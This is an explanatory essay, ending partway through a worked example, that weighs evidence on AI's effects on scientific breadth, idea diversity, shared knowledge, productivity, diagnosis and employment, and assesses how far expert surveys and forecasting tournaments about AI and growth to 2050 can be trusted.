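Each step matters only if the earlier ones hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance should give the whole chain 0.8⁵, or 33%. Certainty about step 1 would raise that only to 41%. A bigger sample therefore helps only a little, because most of the doubt is about the later steps. If a step fails, the long-run claim may still be true for other reasons.

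### Does AI narrow science?

The largest study supporting the claim of stagnation is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* later accepted. They trained a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 used AI, and found that 0.75% did. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

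To measure breadth, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space in which papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how much of this space random batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers, and coverage was smaller in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper.

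The evidence that AI-based research concentrates more on popular topics looks solid. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) examined work from 2004 to 2024 and found that in most fields the five most popular topics' share of AI-based papers was 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. It is less clear whether AI caused this concentration. Hao and colleagues found that scientists adopted AI mainly where data were abundant, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

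The chain is weakest at step 4. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, but people often misread it as the amount by which science has shrunk. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, the rest of science can cover almost the same range of topics as before. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied whole disciplines instead. They measured how much the wording of randomly paired papers differed, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The difference stayed flat in physics and mathematics. Computer science narrowed steadily, but the narrowing began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases about things like licensing and contributor roles.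 Two random papers already overlap so little that this measure might miss modest narrowing, so the study is good evidence against a large narrowing so far but weak evidence against a small one.

One case shows the opposite effect, and its cause is easier to identify. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15–40% relative to proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug development has not shown a similar rise so far. The finding is still consistent with Hao and colleagues' explanation. If AI draws scientists to topics with plentiful data, an AI that supplies data on neglected proteins should lead more of them to study those proteins. Whether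 AI narrows research would then depend on which data it makes available.

AI that proposes research ideas by itself seems to stay close to existing work. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent designs and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas and stayed much closer to the literature they started from. But developers can train models to explore more widely. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that training a small model for originality raised its coverage of different research paradigms from 0.738 to 0.943, on a scale where 1 is full coverage.

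Even a lasting contraction would be evidence about stagnation of inquiry, but the economy could behave differently. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI pushes scientists towards incremental work and only highly capable AI pushes them towards novel work. In these models, incremental work raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, while novel work can slow it.

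### Does AI make ideas alike?

Experiments on writing and brainstorming show causes more clearly, because the researchers decide who uses AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises several from 2024. In one, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, judges rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike. In another, human essays added two to eight times as much diversity to the collection as GPT-4's essays did. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an extreme case, a toy-design task in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the human ideas.

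It is well established that ideas and stories produced with AI are less diverse, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found AI-generated ideas less diverse in all five datasets it compared, but the gap ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. When *Epitome* (2025) repeated the story experiment with 31 writers, AI-assisted stories were 9–11% more similar to each other than the other stories were.

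A typical experiment gives all participants the same model and has them do the same task once. Outside the laboratory, people use different models in different ways, and these differences can affect the results. In a metaphor-writing experiment, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that for people writing in a second language, the conflict between private benefit and collective diversity depended less on whether they used AI than on which language they used it in. Results also go out of date, and *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that every new model needs a new round of human experiments.

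The best evidence that the effect persists outside experiments comes from chess. According to *AI and jobs*, Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert followed 52,000 players who used AI analysis tools. The players improved individually but converged on similar openings. Chess may be more prone to convergence than other fields, though, because winning has one definition and AI plays far better than people do. A novelist or a scientist can gain by being different, and gains more when everyone else's work looks alike. One-off experiments can't measure whether people adapt by making their work more distinctive.

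### Feedback loops in beliefs and training data

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, make a stronger claim than loss of variety. They argue that people and AI can lock one another into false beliefs. In their model, *N* − 1 people each keep observing some unknown quantity. One AI pools their beliefs and broadcasts the result, and people treat the broadcast as independent information even though their own views went into it. They therefore count their own beliefs twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Every trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

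$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

Recycled confidence fades if this value is below 1, and new observations lead everyone to the truth. Above 1, it grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady pace, so early errors become permanent.

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition. With 100 people, the AI and the people need only give each other weights above 0.1. But the result depends on how λ₁ changes as the number of users grows. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, it gives each user a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), and the expression reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's belief more than their own, which some may do but which is a much stronger condition.

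They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, about four political questions. The group's views ended near an extreme on all four. The copies received no new evidence and had instructions on how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but reveals little about how likely it is.

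Qiu and colleagues' real-world data come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The range of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newly trained version. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, they found negative effects on all six measures of diversity, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. They are not yet certain why the drops occurred. So step 1 is still in doubt, and a single year of data can't show that a belief is locked in.

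A related loop could affect AI itself. Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. A toy version shows the cause. Suppose a "model" is just a bell curve fitted to *n* data points, and each generation learns only from *n* points drawn from the previous curve. A finite sample tends to understate the spread, so after *g* generations the expected variance is the original multiplied by

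$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{g}$$

With 100 points per generation, 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations and 13% after 200.

Now suppose that developers keep all the old data, including the original human data, and add *n* new points each time. Each generation's contribution is then a smaller part of the pool, and the surviving share of the variance becomes

$$\prod_{k=1}^{g}\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)$$

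With *n* at 100, this never falls below 98.4% in any generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2024 with language and image models, and Shumailov's team had found only minor degradation when it kept a tenth of the original data. Model collapse is a real effect, but the argument based on it fails at step 3 because developers can choose what they train on. AI models have also kept improving since 2022, while AI-written text has spread across the internet. However, keeping old human data doesn't add new human knowledge.

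### Will people stop adding to shared knowledge?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which AI advice improves decisions at first but then runs down a community's stock of general knowledge. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and personal knowledge, such as how much risk an investor can bear. People gain both through the same effort. Their general knowledge also helps others, but nobody considers this benefit when deciding how hard to study. AI that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to make the effort. If effort responds strongly enough to AI advice and the advice is accurate enough, the stock of general knowledge falls to zero. Beyond a certain point, more accurate AI advice therefore makes people in the model worse off.

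The extreme result depends on people being the only source of general knowledge. When Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar let AI generate some of its own data, the economy can still fall into a trap, but some general knowledge survives. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model lives for a single period, with no older people to pass on what they know, and argues that including them would change the main results. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model and finds that local AI systems trained on nearby or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, while replacing them with one global system makes some learning worse.

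Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, weighs the evidence for the first model and concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed. The main figure is a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as the model would predict. But the figure does not distinguish between losing the first answer to a new problem, which does the community a lot of harm, and losing the thousandth question about a common error, which does almost none.

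### Proofs and diagnoses

AI can also add to general knowledge directly, for instance by proving new theorems. A proof holds up unusually well at most steps of the chain, because it stays true over time and doesn't depend on who reads it. New proofs make the rapid-progress view more probable in fields where a computer can check the answer. But they have little direct effect on income or health, and most sciences need slow experiments to test ideas.

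Medical results bear more directly on people's lives but are harder to verify. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI "doctors" debate a case, ask questions and order tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

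The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the test conditions favoured the AI. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that the doctors were generalists, while a real hospital would give such cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not show what would happen to patients. A separate April study in *Science* partly addresses the second objection. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on actual cases from a Boston emergency department.

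Better diagnosis improves health only when it leads to better treatment. Suppose AI correctly diagnoses 33 more patients in every hundred, the gap in Microsoft's emergency cases. If the correct diagnosis changes treatment for half of them, and the new treatment helps half of those, about eight patients benefit. Both one-half figures are invented assumptions, and they affect the result as much as the 33 does. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients, which could start to replace these assumptions with measurements.

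### Trials of productivity and well-being

Controlled trials of AI's effect on productivity have given conflicting results. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang with 453 professionals, ChatGPT cut the time taken on short writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in their own software projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Both trials used models that are now far out of date, so they are poor guides to today's gains. The programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

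A gain on one task is also smaller when measured over the whole working week. If someone spends a tenth of the week writing, doing that writing in 40% less time frees 4% of the week. Whether output rises by 4% depends on what the person does with the freed time and on whether colleagues can keep up.

Trials of well-being are fewer and shorter. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot built for mental-health treatment, in a trial of 210 adults. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen more among its users than among people on a waiting list. Another four-week trial that year, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial had no group without a chatbot,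 so it couldn't show whether chatbots make people better or worse off overall. Both trials provide little evidence about flourishing over decades, which depends on friendships, work and habits that take years to change.

### The puzzle of young workers

Employment statistics cover whole economies, which deals with step 4, but they again leave the cause uncertain. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. Because this figure is relative, a 5% fall in exposed jobs and a 9% rise elsewhere would also produce it.

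Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to a firm's use of generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms that used it should have cut back more. The Danish result is therefore a good reason to suspect another cause, such as higher interest rates or a correction after the hiring boom of 2021. It does not rule AI out, because a firm that expects to adopt AI might stop hiring beginners beforehand.

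Other data suggest that the overall effect is small. Davis (2026), also cited by Karger and colleagues, finds that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues find that the mix of occupations has been broadly stable.

Even if AI caused the drop, people could cite the drop to support opposite long-run claims. A firm that produces as much with fewer beginners is more productive now. But beginners become experts by doing beginners' work, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a 2025 model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks can harm long-term growth by interrupting that training. Hao and colleagues also found fewer beginners in laboratory teams that used AI, which averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams.

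### The productivity J-curve

Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call the lag between firms' spending on reorganisation and its measured benefits the "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around AI. Statisticians see 100 workers making 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. They don't count the know-how the firm is building as output. In the third year all 100 workers return to production and make 1.15 units each. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 0.90 to 1.15 units per worker, although the true gain over the starting point is 15%. Statisticians therefore understate productivity while the firm is building know-how and overstate productivity growth when that know-how raises output.

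The history of electricity suggests that such a delay makes weak statistics count less against high hopes for AI. Suppose a skeptic gives a decade of weak statistics a probability of 0.8, and an optimist who ignores the J-curve gives it 0.1. Such a decade would then favour the skeptic's view by 8 to 1. An optimist who expects a J-curve might give it 0.6, which would reduce the ratio to 8 to 6.

The J-curve can explain only a limited amount of weak growth, though, and only for a limited time. Unmeasured investment holds down the growth rate only while it is rising as a share of the economy. To take one percentage point off US growth this year, it would have to rise by about 1% of GDP, or roughly $300 billion, and by as much again next year to have the same effect. If this explained a one-point shortfall in growth every year for ten years, American firms would by the end be spending an extra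 tenth of GDP a year on unmeasured know-how. That would be hard to miss in what they pay for training, consultants and software staff.

Recent US productivity figures are not weak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures output per hour in nonfarm businesses and reports each quarter's growth as what it would amount to if it continued for a full year.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
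|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |

The second-quarter figure is the first estimate, which Newsroom America reported in August, and the others come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6%, as Newsroom America reported in November, and revised it by 1.3 points a month later. That revision is larger than the 0.8-point difference between the last two business cycles, so a single quarter's figure is not a good reason to change one's view of the century.

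The average since 2019, 2.3%, is more informative, but it supports several views. Someone who expects steady growth can read it as a return to the post-war norm after a poor decade. An optimist can point out that growth has picked up while firms are still spending heavily on reorganisation. A skeptic can answer that the pick-up began before firms were using much AI, and that manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

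The same release shows that workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This bears on Nordhaus's tests because he would expect the labour share to fall if machines were replacing people easily. But the share had been falling gradually for two decades before ChatGPT, so AI can explain at most part of the decline.

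## What expert forecasts say and how far to trust them

Productivity and employment figures are consistent with several long-run views, so people who want a single number often ask experts for one. But experts have no special information about 2050. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth has usually looked at the past trend and considered how long electricity took to raise productivity. A survey of experts is a useful summary of how informed people weigh the other evidence, but treating it as an independent reason to expect steady growth counts some of the same evidence twice.

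### How much experts expect AI to matter

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people new questions about AI every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy research. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

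In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. It used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they changed society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average probabilities for the higher levels.

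| Level of impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, and a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture. In the summer of 2025 the figures were 63% and 32%. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. These shifts are modest given how quickly AI improved over those nine months, but both surveys came before the mathematical results of the autumn.

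These answers are not forecasts of economic growth. The experts' most popular answer is compatible with steady growth, because income per person kept growing at about 2% a year while electricity transformed factories. Even agriculture is an ambiguous precedent, since growth after the farming transition was very slow by modern standards.

The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert thinks it is as likely to happen by 2050 as after. The overall chance by 2050 is then about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't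 happen this century. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because the medians for different questions may come from different experts.

The institute also asked whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

| Share who expect | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive effect overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
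| People to get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People to get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

These percentages are shares of experts who hold each view, not the probability of each outcome. If every expert were 55% confident that AI would do more good than harm, the top row would show 100%. The bottom row matters especially for flourishing, because about two thirds of experts expect AI to damage relationships, one of the parts of a good life that income is worst at measuring.

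### Growth, income and life satisfaction in 2050

Karger and colleagues' survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, has the most detailed forecasts of US growth. It covers growth overall and growth under slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or even days.

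The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth in 2045–49. The last column gives the median 10th and 90th percentiles, so the typical respondent thought there was an 80% chance that growth would fall in that range if AI progress was rapid.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
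| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

These figures are for total GDP, so growth per person would be lower if the population is still growing. Economists forecast faster growth than the two official long-run projections that Karger and colleagues use for comparison (1.3% and 1.6%), but they are far less optimistic than people like Amodei. For the world in which robots and software outdo people at most things, economists forecast slower growth than the average of about 4.1% in the United States between 1951 and 1973.

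The economists' most common explanation was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that rapid progress could hold back growth by driving people out of work or causing unrest.

Their other median forecasts for 2050 bear more directly on how people would live.

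| Economists' forecast for 2050 | Recent value | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |
| Average life satisfaction | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The last row uses the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). Economists expect life satisfaction to be, if anything, slightly lower with moderate or rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Superforecasters expect 7.0 at all three speeds. A difference of 0.2 points is too small to make much of, and economists have no special skill at forecasting happiness. Still, the forecasts show no gain in life satisfaction even when productivity growth doubles from 2% to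 4%. The medians don't show whether respondents expected AI to leave people's lives much as they were, or to bring large gains offset by large losses.

The forecast in the household income row is oddly low. The economists' growth forecasts for rapid progress imply an economy about 2.3 times as large in 2050 as in 2025, but the economists expect median household income to be only 24% higher than in 2023. Inequality explains part of the gap, since they expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71%, and the workers' share of output to fall by ten percentage points. But the gap is so wide that there is probably another cause too. Respondents may have forecast each quantity from its own past without checking that their answers were consistent.

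### How accurate the forecasters have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

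| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The four results are far from independent, because the same advances in language models drove all of them. Multiplying the likelihood ratios in each row, which gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the domain experts, therefore overstates the evidence. The Olympiad result alone gives a ratio of 3.7 to 1, and the right figure for all four is probably closer to that than to 65. That is still meaningful evidence for trusting the domain experts over the superforecasters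 on AI capabilities.

These forecasters expected far more of green technology than it delivered, so they are not too cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and domain experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The forecasters therefore underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in physical equipment. If this pattern holds for AI, they will keep underestimating what models can do, but may not underestimate anything that requires factories, power lines or robots.

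Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was probably enough to beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, but it was not enough to beat the trend rule.

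The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. For long-run claims about AI, "extend the trend" is also ambiguous. Extending the trend in income per person gives a forecast of 2% annual growth, while extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI can do gives a forecast of AI that can do year-long tasks by the end of the decade. Forecasters have to judge which trend will end, because no simple rule determines that.

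The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about various risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is only limited evidence against a connection, because the most and least accurate groups differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, and with so few questions, luck could easily hide a real one. The long-run beliefs were also about catastrophe, not growth. Still, for now, a good record on questions about next year is a poor reason to prefer someone's view of 2100. The 25-year geopolitical forecasts, where specialists in nuclear proliferation did well, remain some of the best evidence that skill at long-run forecasting exists.

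The panel's newer forecasts of AI capabilities also look low. In spring 2026, the institute asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If the task length at 80% reliability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's measure at 50% reliability has lately done, AI would go from Mythos's level to eight hours in about five months.

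### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from August and September 2025 on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of experts gave 10% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more.

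Those who gave low figures argued that the problems needed deep new concepts, which language models could not produce, and that people had solved only one in 25 years. Those who gave high figures pointed to Olympiad medals and to a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

Events moved much faster than the median forecast. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, in September 2026. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer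 check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

As worded, however, the question is still open, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis "the most classical and compelling" of the problems. But AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute does not consider a computer's verification enough under its rules, because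 people must also understand the proof.

A solution from September 2026 cannot satisfy the two-year rule before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be "no" and the scores will be a poor measure of foresight about AI. An expert who gave 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, while someone who foresaw exactly what AI would do but overlooked the rule and answered 90% will get 0.81. The answer for 2030 may well be "yes", but the only prize so far came more than seven years after publication. LEAP also requires a panel of mathematicians to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely without AI. That last condition could be hard to establish for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

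The experts' forecasts for 2027 suggest that their low forecasts for 2030 came from underestimating AI rather than from reading the rules carefully. Because of the waiting period, a "yes" by 2027 required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025, within about four months of the survey. Mayland noticed this and said 2%. The median expert said 10%, which is hard to explain unless many experts ignored the waiting period. If they did, their 20% for 2030 was mostly a judgement about mathematics, and it now looks much too low. Mayland said 40% for 2030, largely because he took Hassabis's statement seriously.

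After OpenAI's result, LEAP's superforecasters made a shorter-term forecast, giving a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was then solved. One such miss proves little, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, but it adds to the four results from the XPT. All of these misses were in mathematics or on tests with definite answers. They are a good reason to raise forecasts of AI in similar fields, but a much weaker reason to raise forecasts of GDP.

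### Who answered

The results of an expert survey depend on which experts reply. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the questionnaire. It took eight hours on average, and they could claim $100 an hour. After checks on qualifications, the sample had 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The economists were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included every Nobel laureate in the subject.

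The researchers gave more weight to economists whose experience level or continent was under-represented, and this hardly changed the results. But weighting corrects only for measured traits, so it can't correct for a difference in outlook between economists who were willing to spend a working day on forecasts about AI and the great majority who were not. Such a difference could bias the forecasts in either direction. People who find AI exciting may have been keener to take part, while those who expect it to transform everything within five years may have been too busy developing AI to participate.

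A forecaster's profession seems to affect their forecasts less than one might expect. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in 408 pairings. It found a significant difference in only 32, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. So a different mix of professions would probably not have changed the results much. People with extreme views, whatever their profession, are missing from these surveys.

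### What they were asked and shown

LEAP's own question about AI scenarios shows how wording can mislead readers as well as respondents. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" for 2030, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower can reasonably answer 23%. So can an expert who sees a 23% chance that AI will advance so fast that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first expert is sure that most of the panel won't choose "rapid", so the answer alone doesn't give the probability of rapid progress. The AGI question from 2026 avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

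Critics objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, since it included household robots that can load a dishwasher. The institute replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That is reasonable, but it means two people who choose "slow" may be imagining very different worlds. Progress towards the slow scenario has also been uneven. METR's 27-hour horizon suggests that AI has already reached, or nearly reached, the software part four years early, but there is no comparable sign that it has reached the household robot part.

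For very unlikely events, the format of the answer can greatly change the forecast. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Forecasts of 2% or 3% growth are much less sensitive to the format, because people have a feel for such numbers, but that may not be true of forecasts of the chance of 30% growth.

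Karger and colleagues also raise the problem that their survey displayed past data prominently beside each question. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, and the overall forecasts were close to the displayed figures. Economists forecast GDP growth of 2.5% beside a chart showing recent growth of 2.4%, and life satisfaction of 6.7 beside a chart showing 6.72. This closeness doesn't establish how much the display mattered, since economists know the growth rate without a chart. Hiding the past data from a random half of respondents would test its effect.

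Staying close to the past makes forecasts more accurate in ordinary times, and the simple rules that beat individual forecasters in the XPT only did this. But if the trend breaks, forecasters who stay close to the past will all be wrong together, and people consult these surveys to find out whether it will break.

### What the experts disagree about

Growth forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they disagree about what better AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separate these two sources of disagreement by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of GDP growth in 2030. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which measure each forecaster's own uncertainty.

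| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

Now pool the two, by picking one at random and drawing an outcome from that person's forecast. The pooled chance of rapid progress is 25%. Since A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, A has four fifths of the weight in that scenario, and pooled growth there is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other scenario, where A has two fifths of the weight, it is 2.24%. The total variance is 6.05, which comes from four places:

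1. Each forecaster is unsure about growth even when the pace of AI progress is given. Averaging the squared standard deviations gives 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
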